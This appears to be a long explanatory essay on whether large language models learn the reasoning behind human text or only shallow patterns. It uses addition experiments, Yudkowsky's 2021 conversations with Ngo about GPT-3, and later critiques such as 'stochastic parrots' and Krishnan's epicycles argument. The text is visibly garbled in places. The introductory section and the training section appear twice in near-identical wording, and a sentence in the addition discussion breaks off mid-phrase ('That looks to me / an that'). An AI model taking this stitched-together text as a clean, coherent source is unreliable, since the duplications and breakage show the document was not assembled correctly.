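# Whether large language models learn the thinking behind human text or only shallow patterns in it

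## How language models are trained, and what "pattern" and "generator" mean

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers disagree about what a model learns as it gets better at this task. Some think text reflects so much of its authors' thinking that a good enough predictor must learn to do much of that thinking itself. Others think models learn surface regularities, which look like thinking until a model is given a case unlike those in its training text. A third view is that models learn deep processes that differ from human ones.

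### Training a predictor

Language models process text in units called tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. The model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training software then feeds the network passages of real text. At each point the network gives its probabilities for the next token, and the software adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is small if the network gave the actual token a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. The average penalty is called the loss, or cross-entropy. This task is called next-token prediction, and doing it over a huge body of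 mostly human text is called pretraining.

Much of the argument began with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The model has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, about four-fifths from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*).

This procedure doesn't specify how the network should arrive at its probabilities. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares training to evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. Similarly, training shapes the network to predict text, but what happens inside it is a separate question. So I think saying that a model "only predicts the next word" doesn't explain how it makes those predictions, though the comparison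 doesn't show that the process is deep either.

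## How language models are trained, and what "pattern" and "generator" mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers disagree about what a model learns as it gets good at this task. Some think text reflects so much of its writers' thinking that a good enough predictor must learn to do much of that thinking itself. Others think the model learns surface patterns, which pass for thinking until it is given a case unlike those in its training text. A third group thinks models learn deep processes that differ from human ones.

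### Training a predictor

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks, or short runs of digits. The model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions that use adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training software then feeds the network passages of real text. At each point in a passage, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual token more probable. The lower the probability the network gave the actual token, the larger the penalty for that prediction. The average penalty is the model's loss, or cross-entropy. This task is called next-token prediction, and training on it with a huge body of mostly human text is called pretraining.

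Much of the argument began with GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, about four-fifths of them from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia.

This procedure doesn't specify how the network should arrive at its probabilities. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares training to evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. Training likewise shaped the network to predict text, so saying that a model "only predicts the next word" doesn't explain how it makes those predictions. We would need evidence to show that anything deep happens inside the network, and Alexander's comparison doesn't provide it.

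A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, describes it as "a predictor, not an assistant". Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper does. To get answers from GPT-3, Brown and colleagues usually put solved examples, typically 10 to 100, before the question and let the model continue the series, without changing its parameters.

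### What developers have added since GPT-3

Late-2026 systems also go through post-training, which trains a base model further, first on example answers, then on human judgements of which of two answers is better, then on problems where a program can check the result, such as a mathematical answer or code that must pass tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (2026) describes "substantial post-training" of this general kind and mentions the crowd workers who choose between answers. Anthropic also used synthetic data alongside material from the internet, so human writing is no longer the only source of training text.

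The other large change is chain of thought, intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token. If it writes out its steps, it can do more computation on the problem and use earlier results in later steps, much as a person uses scratch paper.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examines how post-training affects this scratch work. Dalton gave addition problems to versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. He then had versions give the final answer from steps that another version had written. Given the same steps, every version did about equally well. All of them did better with steps written by the version from the last stage, which had trained on automatically checked problems. In this small model,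 that stage seems to have improved the ability to write useful steps more than the ability to use them.

Developers differ on how much of a modern model's ability they attribute to pretraining and how much to later techniques. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats pretraining as the source of a model's abilities and the later techniques as ways to elicit them. The essay tracks log-perplexity, another name for the loss, on the company's own code. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems when it moved to a model at about 0.76.

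Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, which he says "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of his figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a better predictor than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149. The test settings varied, so small differences mean little. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly reads OpenAI's curve as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that pretraining began to improve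 again in 2026.

These figures don't show whether reinforcement learning taught the model new skills or elicited skills it had already learned from prediction, since either could produce a large gain at constant loss. Dalton cites Venhoff and colleagues (2025) as evidence for elicitation. They found that base models often contain the mechanisms that reasoning models use. Either way, an achievement by a 2026 system is not by itself evidence of what a model learns from predicting human text. GPT-3 provides clearer evidence of that, though it is a much weaker model.

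### Adding by table and adding by rule

Suppose a web page contains the line "478 + 256 = 734". The process that produced the line is its generator. If a person worked out the sum, the human generator is that person's thinking, which probably went column by column: 8 and 6 make 14, write 4 and carry 1; 7 and 5 and 1 make 13, write 3 and carry 1; 4 and 2 and 1 make 7. The line is a trace, the text that the thinking left behind, and it doesn't show the carrying.

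A program could predict the "734" by looking it up. There are a thousand whole numbers below 1,000, counting zero, so an addition table with a row and a column for each would have a million entries. The table would give the right sum for any two of these numbers, but it would have no answer if either number were 1,000 or more. A table for numbers of up to 100 digits would need 10^200 entries, which no computer could store.

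The carrying rule takes a few lines. You start at the right with a carry of 0. In each column, you add the two digits and the carry, write down the last digit of the result, and carry 1 if the result is 10 or more, otherwise 0. You then move one column left and repeat, and at the end you write down any carry that remains. This works for numbers of any length. It does require the hundred sums of two single digits, which children learn by heart, so a learner can have a general procedure and still have memorised a good deal.

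Many methods fall between the table and the rule. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives right answers on a limited range of inputs. For example, one heuristic is that a sum of numbers ending in 8 and 6 ends in 4. Another is that four hundred and seventy-something plus two hundred and fifty-something lies between 720 and 738. Together they leave only 724 and 734, and a program that guessed between those two would look fairly competent without ever carrying. Such heuristics are shallow patterns if they work on cases close to those seen in training and fail when the underlying situation changes.

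The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the contrast long before GPT-3. His *Artificial Addition* (2007) imagines a world in which people can add without knowing how they do it. Their engineers build calculators by entering sums by hand, and the machines return an error for 200 plus 200. Yudkowsky objects that such a device plays back knowledge from a process it doesn't contain. One of the story's confused experts proposes that a machine should learn arithmetic by exploring the Web, which is roughly what OpenAI tried thirteen years later with GPT-3.

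GPT-3 learned neither a table of sums nor the rule for adding them. Brown and colleagues gave it 2,000 sums of two numbers below 1,000, drawn at random from the million described above, and it got 80.2% right. They searched the training text for the same sums in two common written forms and found 17. Memory of those lines could explain about 1% of the answers, though the search would have missed sums in other formats. Wrong answers often came from a failure to carry, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign that GPT-3 was attempting the computation. The carrying rule works for numbers of any length, but GPT-3's accuracy fell to about 25% at four digits and 9–10% at five. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models of that period did better on numbers that were common in their training text, which should make no difference to a program that carries. It also reports that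 the models received long numbers cut into tokens at unpredictable places, which would hamper even a program that had the rule.

Better models come closer to following the rule, but still not perfectly. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from 2025 on random sums of up to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer in every model that couldn't run code. In many of the wrong answers, the model had added the right digits but with one number shifted sideways by a few places. In others, it had carried when a column came to 9, or failed to carry when a column came to 10. These two kinds of error made up 92.4% of the mistakes by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.

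Close-carry errors behaved like independent slips: with a chance *p* of a slip at each of *n* close carries, the chance of getting them all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. In random sums roughly one column in five is a close carry. At a slip rate of 1%, a 100-digit sum with 19 of them would therefore escape such errors about 83% of the time. That looks to me

an that these models were running something like the carrying rule, unreliably; a lookup table would have no reason to fail at carries in particular. The models also write a sum from its leftmost digit, while carries travel from the right, so without scratch work the first digit may depend on columns not yet worked out.

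Networks of this type can hold a far more reliable addition procedure. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote one directly into the parameters of two small models. All ten attempts scored 100% at every length up to 30 digits, although the agent had been able to run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits. A carry could still get lost in a run of five to eight or more columns that each summed to 9. The open question is therefore mainly what such networks learn in training.

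Dalton could read the carries off Olmo 3's internal activity, but when he tried to switch a carry there, the answer changed as the rule predicts in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs. The model may not use that information as the rule requires, or his tools may have missed the place where it does, so looking inside the model doesn't straightforwardly answer the question.

### Three questions

The debate often runs together three questions that addition helps to keep apart:

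- (a) Does the model learn general procedures, or only surface regularities?
- (b) Are those procedures the ones that people use?
- (c) Do they reach far enough to produce new ideas?

None of them asks whether models have experiences.

A yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. A pocket calculator has a general procedure for addition, but it uses binary circuits rather than a human method, and nobody expects it to produce a new idea. A child who has mastered carrying uses a procedure that is both general and human, but also produces nothing new. A program could find something new by trying vast numbers of combinations of known tricks and checking each one. That would be a yes to (c), even though the process would bear little resemblance to human thought and the tricks might each be narrow.

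Question (a) also has no single answer for a whole model. GPT-3 was better at arithmetic with three-digit numbers than with five-digit ones, and a model may have a sound procedure for sums but only shallow patterns for another task.

The answer to question (b) depends on the level of description. Alexander describes Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents positions in the line as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. No typist would describe the task that way, but Alexander points out that people have no access to their own neural machinery either, and that neuroscientists describe how the brain tracks location in terms of similarly strange shapes. If (b) is about neurons and parameters, it is hard to answer for either people or models. It is easier to answer if it is about steps a person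 could write down, such as carrying the one.

People who believe that text carries its authors' thinking and people who expect models to learn deep but alien machinery both answer yes to (a), but they disagree about (b). Yudkowsky's 2021 claim that GPT-3 has memorised shallow patterns is about (a), and it concerns a base model.

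## Yudkowsky's 2021 claim that GPT-3 holds memorised shallow patterns

Yudkowsky made this claim in the autumn of 2021, during a series of long typed conversations with several other researchers about whether people could keep very capable AI under control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the logs. His remarks on GPT-3 come mostly from two conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about control.

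Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any single point as his main idea, because he had picked his answers to suit Ngo's questions. He repeated the request in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2021), after Rohin Shah wrote "his main argument" in a draft summary for a newsletter. He made his remarks on GPT-3 in reply to particular questions, not as a worked-out theory of language models.

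### What he said about GPT-3

In his first conversation with Yudkowsky, on 5 September, Ngo suggested that an AI might become far better than people at understanding the world, or at proving theorems, without much drive to act in the world. He thought GPT-3 was some evidence for this, because it could do a number of reasoning tasks but didn't seem to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was a complicated case. He described it as an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", and said it was very unlike the way natural selection built humans. If he was right, GPT-3 doesn't reason well, so its lack of goals is little evidence about whether an AI that does reason well would have them.

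He added that he suspected "Stack More Layers" alone would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as widely capable as a person. Stack More Layers is a nickname for making the same kind of network bigger, where a layer is one round of the network's computation. His reason was that gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's parameters, had not found "sufficiently deep problem-solving patterns" in GPT-3.

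Memorising patterns is different from memorising sentences. GPT-3 wrote many sentences that nobody had written before, but Yudkowsky complained that it made them by remixing memorised patterns. His description matches the heuristics in the addition example, which fall between the table of sums and the carrying rule.

Ngo had described an imaginary AI with a "shallow" grasp of how to make things happen. Yudkowsky took this to mean that the AI had memorised a great many patterns from a large dataset. He said you could test for this by giving it an example mildly outside the dataset and seeing it fail. He would have liked to illustrate the test by saying that a future GPT-4 might learn to answer 27 × 18 and still be unable to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. But Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code, had already convinced him that those two abilities are closely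 related.

Whether GPT-3 passes depends on how far "mildly outside" is, since it could usually add three-digit numbers but not five-digit ones. Yudkowsky expected networks to work some way beyond their training. He mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000, and he said that another factor of ten wouldn't surprise him.

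Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3 again on 4 October, when Ngo wanted to compare it with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought such a person was far ahead of GPT-3. Ngo agreed about common sense but was much less sure about abstract scientific topics, where GPT-3 at least recognised the terms. He proposed an experiment in which the person studies an economics textbook for a month and then answers basic questions, such as whether inflation goes up when a government prints more money.

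Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned its answers from a textbook. He said a fair comparison would have the person read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation, then write some and have a judge decide whether they sounded real. He agreed that GPT-3 had a real advantage in breadth, but said that the breadth "doesn't add up" because GPT-3 lacks the depth of even a 10th-percentile person. He said AI could now do "a subhumanly shallow kind of thinking". He expected that once AI can do some kind of thinking at all, it will soon do more of it than the whole human species.

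He guessed that after perhaps a year with an editor, the person could learn to write better economics than GPT-3 while still not understanding any economics. So on his view, fluent writing is weak evidence of depth in people too. Multiplication was his better example, because long multiplication works on numbers the learner has never seen, which is much closer to what he meant by depth than writing well about economics. He thought many people at the 10th percentile could learn long multiplication up to six digits if they were paid well enough, and would then easily beat GPT-3.

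### What he meant by deep

Yudkowsky used "deep pattern" to mean machinery that people reuse on problems that look nothing alike. Human ancestors made stone handaxes and dealt with other humans, and their descendants prove theorems with much the same brains. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had pointed out that people have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". He told Ngo that anyone who knew what people carry over from handaxes to theorems would expect it to carry over in the other direction too. An AI that learned to prove theorems the way humans do might therefore also be good at making handaxes or manipulating people.

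He compared this to driving. A system that drives red cars very well will be very nearly able to drive blue ones, even if it has never encountered a blue car, because nothing important about driving depends on the car's colour. Yudkowsky thought mathematics, science and the pursuit of power in the real world had more in common than Ngo realised, though he didn't think they were as alike as driving red and blue cars.

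Yudkowsky described what they have in common most exactly as a search. You can choose an input *x*, a function *R* gives the result of choosing it, and a function *S* scores that result. The problem is to find an *x* for which *S*(*R*(*x*)) is high. For a toolmaker, *x* is a series of blows, *R*(*x*) is the stone that they leave, and *S* is how well it cuts. For a mathematician, *x* is a series of steps, *R*(*x*) is what they establish, and *S* is whether that is the theorem she wanted. Yudkowsky called this kind of thinking consequentialism. He said that people contain only fragments of it, but that those fragments are why a person can get food in one environment and then get food again in a different one.

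This can't be all there is to depth. A chess program also searches for moves with high-scoring results, yet Yudkowsky ranked IBM's chess program Deep Blue below DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which he thought was "legitimately" thinking more deeply. Neither program can make a handaxe, and the search has to cover many kinds of problems, including ones for which nobody has supplied *R* and *S* in advance.

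On 4 October Ngo asked which mental steps someone would need to invent nanotechnology, which for Yudkowsky meant very small machines of a kind no one has yet built. Yudkowsky listed thinking outside the box, discarding generalisations that had governed one's earlier answers and even one's questions, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask and how to answer them. The inventor would also have to do this in unfamiliar fields, where simulating a billion examples to train a network would take too many resources. He said these things had an "un-GPT-3-like quality of depth". He thought some steps in science are very shallow, many are in between and a few are very deep, and that a scientist who lacks any one kind gets no partial credit.

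He also doubted that AGI would look exactly like GPT-3 because GPT-3 had no equivalent of the search depth setting in MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which could be increased to get better play. Chain of thought has since given language models something close to such a setting. Later systems are therefore an imperfect test of what he said about Stack More Layers, since their developers did more than add layers.

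### Why he thought GPT-3 lacked depth

Yudkowsky remarked briefly that GPT-3 was built very differently from the way natural selection built humans, and Ngo supplied the detail. He pointed to the genomic bottleneck, which means that parents can't pass on what they know through their genes, so each child has to learn about the world afresh. Ngo thought people would be much worse at novel tasks if the bottleneck had been looser. He also noted that humans evolved while running around trying to survive rather than solving maths problems. Yudkowsky agreed with all of this and later cited the bottleneck as a reason humans generalise.

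The argument is that the human genome is too small to store the answers to the problems people face, so evolution had to produce a brain that could work them out. The genome is about three billion letters long, and only some of it concerns the brain. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could store far more, so there was less pressure in training to learn general rules. This makes it plausible that GPT-3 memorised more than a person does, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 only memorised. No network has room for every passage that someone might ask it to continue, and training rewards a general rule whenever one predicts better than the stored cases.

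Yudkowsky's other reason, drawn from history, was that complicated systems usually have thresholds as well as smooth trends. He thought people imagine a single smooth curve only when they don't know the details. Humans crossed a threshold with communication or culture, and he expected AI to have "weird thresholds" too. Science seemed to him like another. He argued that humans must be only just capable of it, because if less intelligence were enough, our less intelligent ancestors would have done science earlier. On this view, you can't expect a little science from adding more of the same to something well below the threshold.

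Ngo didn't think the human case applied to AI. He said culture arrived suddenly because humans had no other intelligent species to learn it from. He expected AI to develop among people who do whatever it can't yet do, which should make the thresholds less abrupt. He also thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans were only just able to do science, and suggested that they were only just capable of civilisation instead. Shah, in his exchange with Yudkowsky, expected AI heuristics to become "less and less shallow" gradually, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change between having many heuristics and being able to plan. This part of the argument seems weaker than the part about the bottleneck, because human history is a single case and Ngo gave a specific reason why it might mislead.

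### What he would not say

Yudkowsky mostly kept his views about what GPT-3 was missing to himself. He told Ngo that he was reluctant to speculate in print about clever ways to reach AGI, and that anyone really clever would also keep quiet about what Stack More Layers lacked. He argued that publishing a true theory of how to build AGI harms the world by helping people build it, while an argument that rests on a false theory is unsound. He offered his list of mental steps hoping it was too vague to help developers.

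Another reason he gave was that he had tried to explain the general idea before and failed. He thought people might need exercises to see the same structure in many places, as a child may need to count apples and then money before seeing that the order of adding never matters. He hadn't worked out which exercises to set.

Yudkowsky offered an argument about bias in place of the specifics. Someone who doesn't know how a watch works might think the minute hand and the second hand are separate things that move at different speeds. Looking inside would show that they share a battery and a timing mechanism. Yudkowsky argued that Ngo, even before he understood intelligence, should likewise expect any real knowledge of it to make different abilities look more connected.

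Ngo answered that people who don't know the mechanisms also have the opposite bias, a tendency to lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears and so would assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. Ngo also said that looking into the details had moved him away from Yudkowsky's views on some questions about how fast AI would advance. Given both biases, it isn't clear which way someone who doesn't know the mechanisms should lean, and the argument can't replace looking at the details.

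Ngo pressed the point in comments reprinted in Shah and Yudkowsky's log. He compared hearing about consequentialism to hearing the investor George Soros call something a prediction of his theory of reflexivity, because the listener can't tell whether the concept is definite enough to predict anything. So he asked for impressive predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity could help to predict the planet Neptune, he argued, but nobody expects a prediction like that from probability theory, because it is a tool for organising what we know. That may be a fair defence of consequentialism as an abstraction, but it is less help with GPT-3, because whether a particular network contains deep patterns is a question of fact about that network.

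### The ABC conjecture

During the September conversation, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it ruled out very little, and later gave an example. If aliens would save the world in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture that a machine could check, he said, it might be worth trying to build a "shallow mind" to find one. It would set itself problems and solve them, and so memorise a vast number of fairly shallow patterns in proofs. It would never abstract mathematics as deeply as people do, but the width of its memory and the depth of its search might be enough. He wasn't sure this would work.

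The conjecture is about sums *a* + *b* = *c* of positive whole numbers with no common factor. It compares *c* with the product of the distinct primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. The product is usually much bigger than *c*. For 4 + 11 = 15, it is 2 × 11 × 3 × 5 = 330. Occasionally it is smaller, as with 5 + 27 = 32, where it is 5 × 3 × 2 = 30. The conjecture is that *c* is rarely much larger than the product. More exactly, if you raise the product to any fixed power above 1, even 1.001, only finitely many sums have a *c* larger than the result.

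Yudkowsky added "if you think it hasn't already been proven" because mathematicians disagree about whether it has been. According to Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* (2025), Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof in 2012, but Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix found what they considered a gap that he couldn't repair, and few people outside a small group around Mochizuki accept the proof. This is presumably why the aliens wanted a proof that a machine could check.

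The mind Yudkowsky imagined would be more than a larger GPT-3. He told Ngo that people proving theorems set themselves goals, such as a smaller theorem to prove on the way. A mathematician built along GPT-3's lines, he said, would need an outer framework to direct the search, like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The network would suggest promising steps and the framework would select which to follow up. Such a system could try and discard a huge number of bad ideas, because checking a formal proof takes little computation.

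Because he said this in 2021, someone who shares his view can accept that an AI has proved a famous theorem and still call it shallow without inventing an excuse afterwards. But the view is then harder to test. A proof can't refute it, since a shallow mind might have found the proof, and the lack of a proof would hardly have confirmed it. You would need to know how the AI found the proof, for example whether it came up with a new concept or tried millions of combinations of old ones. You might also ask whether it could do anything comparable outside mathematics.

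It is also hard to judge how deep a task is. Yudkowsky warned on 4 October that AI will tend to surprise people first on the tasks that need less depth than they expected. Many people had thought Go would require deep thought, but AI mastered it early. Driving looked suited to machine learning, but the last 0.1% of situations remained unsolved. He therefore took GPT-3 as evidence partly that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and partly that GPT-3's task needed less depth than he had expected. Both conclusions are reasonable, but anyone can call a task shallow once an AI has done it, so the idea is only useful with some measure of depth that doesn't depend on what AI has already done.

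He did make predictions about science, which he thought deeper than mathematics. He was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not start producing reasonable, correct science papers. For a GPT-5 with the same design as GPT-3 but more layers and more training, he still said "largely 'nope'". He then considered whether people might manage it within five years by using shallow methods in any way at all. He said a system that did so might have learned a set of shallow things that "adds up to deep stuff". He also considered a scientist who has 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He couldn't absolutely rule that out, but it would surprise him.

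The GPT-5 that OpenAI released had a good deal of post-training, so it isn't the system he made his prediction about. The five years ran out in October 2026. By then OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). But Yudkowsky had already made an allowance for mathematics. An AI that does excellent science would also count as deep under one of his two possibilities and not under the other, so the papers alone won't show which is right.

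### What he granted, and what he has said since

About ten minutes before he called GPT-3 a mass of shallow patterns, Yudkowsky conceded to Ngo that it had a simpler design and generalised more than even he had argued in his debate with Hanson years earlier. In that debate, Hanson had expected AI to need training in many separate domains, with little carrying over between them, and Yudkowsky had expected more to carry over. Yudkowsky's two statements about GPT-3 can both be true, since a system can carry over more than Hanson expected and still much less than a person does. If so, "shallow" compares GPT-3 with people and doesn't mean that nothing in it generalises.

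In October Ngo asked whether GPT-3 was evidence for the researcher Paul Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. MIRI summarises Christiano as holding that GPT-3 was already essentially AGI technology, and that developers only needed to keep scaling it up. Yudkowsky said GPT-3 was some evidence for the similar view of Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like a prediction of it. Yudkowsky said he hadn't made any particular predictions about what AI would do before AGI. He still didn't believe that a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, would straightforwardly match a human.

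Yudkowsky also did not claim that training on text could never produce depth. Ngo described a plan to train a model on scientific papers until it came up with credible hypotheses about nanotechnology, and said that one step of it seemed like magic to him. Yudkowsky did not rule out that such training could work, but replied that if it did, the model would probably no longer be shallow enough to be safe. His claim was about GPT-3 and how far its design would scale, and he left open what a much better predictor would contain. In 2023 he argued that predicting people very well might take more intelligence than the people have.

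He also raised his estimate of how far scaling could go that year. After OpenAI released GPT-4, he said that in some ways it was "a bit beyond" where he had thought the approach would scale. He supposed that OpenAI had kept roughly the design of GPT-3 and used perhaps twenty times as much computing power, and he thought the result might be just barely a general intelligence, or a narrow one. He had expected a further discovery first, then something more clearly general. Instead he found GPT-4 on the threshold, "neither here nor there". This counts against his 2021 suspicion about Stack More Layers. It also fits poorly with the idea of sharp thresholds, since he could not say which side of one GPT-4 was on. He said he was trying not to repeat his mistake, and that GPT-5 might be more unambiguously general.

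He still saw shallowness two years later, though he described it differently. *The Shallowness of Current AIs* (2025) is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares, who had moderated the conversations with Ngo. It gives four examples:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in loops while playing a simple Pokémon game.
- KataGo, a Go program among the best players in the world, blundered against a predictable series of moves, and engineers still couldn't make it robust two years later.
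- Models that take images as well as text had trouble with clocks and calendars that most ten-year-olds can read.
- Models gave the usual trick answer to a well-known riddle about a doctor even when someone had changed the riddle so that the plain answer was right.

The riddle fits the 2021 definition best, because the models respond to the familiar wording even though the situation it describes has changed. The clocks may have more to do with vision than with reasoning. KataGo isn't a language model, but its blind spot shows that a system can be better than nearly every human and still miss something a beginner would notice. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledged that AI could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and wrote that it wasn't clear how long the shallowness would last. In 2021 Yudkowsky had treated shallowness as a reason to think that scaling alone would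 fall short, but by 2025 he thought it might go away.

In November 2026, after Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods should generalise to anything "you can definitely test". He didn't mention shallowness or depth in the comment, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The comment is compatible with the kind of mind Yudkowsky had imagined for the ABC conjecture, one that relies on memory and search where answers are easy to check. In 2021 he expected depth to matter most in work like inventing nanotechnology, where real tests are expensive and there are never enough examples to train on.

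## Later arguments that models fit patterns without the thinking behind them

Yudkowsky mostly declined to say what GPT-3 was missing. Others who consider language models shallow have been more specific, and they disagree about what is missing.

### Parrots and libraries

The best-known version of this argument dates from March 2021, a few months before Yudkowsky's conversations with Ngo, when Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in a paper mostly about the costs and harms of building ever larger ones. They meant that a model strings words together according to how words combine in its training text, with no reference to what they mean. The claim would be wrong if a model kept track of the situation a text describes and used it to predict what comes next, and researchers have since looked inside models for signs of this.

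People soon used the phrase as a put-down, much like "just a next-token predictor". In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander objects that such phrases describe how a system was trained, not how it works. Besides comparing this training with evolution, he compares it with learning in the brain. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better. Knowing that tigers pounce helps someone who meets one predict what will happen next. Similarly, a child learns to add partly because she needs addition to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", yet nobody would say that she is merely predicting sounds.

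This is a good answer to anyone who argues from the training task alone, but it can't show that a model has learned anything like addition. Alexander says only that the inside of a model "probably" looks like a world model, an internal representation of how things are structured. He also accepts that people and models may differ in important ways because they learned to predict different things.

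Some people call large language models cultural technologies. Henry Farrell, in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, traces this view to Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who compare the models to writing, print, libraries and internet search, which all help people pass on what others have found out. If a toy lights up only when certain blocks are on it, a child can experiment by trying the blocks one by one until she knows which ones matter. A language model learns from what people have written about such toys. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik therefore expect models to be poor at working out the structure of a new and changing world, and Farrell writes that children do better than models at discovering new causal relationships.

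This view is more favourable to models than Bender and Gebru's. Text contains much of the knowledge that people have gained by experiment, and a model can summarise it and pass it on. Farrell, a political scientist, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also compare models to markets and bureaucracies, which simplify what no single person could take in. They describe human culture as a store of formulas, templates and stereotypes. A machine that combined these in new ways could be very useful without doing experiments.

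If a model discovered a causal relationship that nobody had recorded, by trying things out and learning from the results, that would be evidence against the view. The view is also easier to defend for a base model such as GPT-3 than for later systems. Post-training on automatically checked problems gives a model feedback that doesn't come from human text, although passing a software test is still very different from handling a toy.

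### Krishnan on patterns and generators

In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, Rohit Krishnan (2025) argues that models learn the patterns in their data and often miss the process that generated them. This objection would apply even to a learner that could handle physical objects. The title refers to the circles riding on other circles that Ptolemy used to predict the positions of the planets. Astronomers could improve the fit by adding more epicycles, and the method worked well for planets they had already observed. But it couldn't predict the motion of a planet they hadn't observed, whereas Newton's inverse-square law of gravity applies to any planet.

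Any set of data could have come from more than one program. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 could come from a program that keeps adding two, from one that adds two and stops at 8, or from a stored list. Infinitely many longer programs print the same numbers, so something in the training has to favour the right one.

Krishnan cites Gold's theorem, a 1967 result about learning from examples. Suppose a game allows either every whole number or only those up to some limit, and you have to work out the rule from a series of allowed numbers. If you conclude that there is no limit when the limit is really a million, no allowed number will reveal the mistake, though an example of a forbidden number would. If you always guess the lowest limit that fits what you have seen, you will never be right when there is no limit. So no way of guessing from allowed numbers alone is sure to settle on the right rule in every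 case.

The theorem gives Krishnan less support than it seems to. It shows that neither people nor models can be guaranteed to find the exact rule every time. A model is also better placed than the player in the game, because it has to divide its probability among all the possible next tokens. If it reserves some for numbers above a million and none ever turns up, its predictions score slightly worse each time, so the absence of those numbers is evidence it can learn from.

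Krishnan also trained small networks of the type used in language models on elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be on or off in eight combinations, so the whole rule fits in a table with eight entries. He also tried data made by combining three or four simple wave equations. He treats both as cases where a network can fit the data without finding the rule. He cites other researchers who trained a model on planetary orbits and found that it predicted positions without learning the law of gravity. He includes a caveat from two chatbots he consulted that the orbit study shows the network didn't learn the law under that training, but doesn't show that it couldn't represent it.

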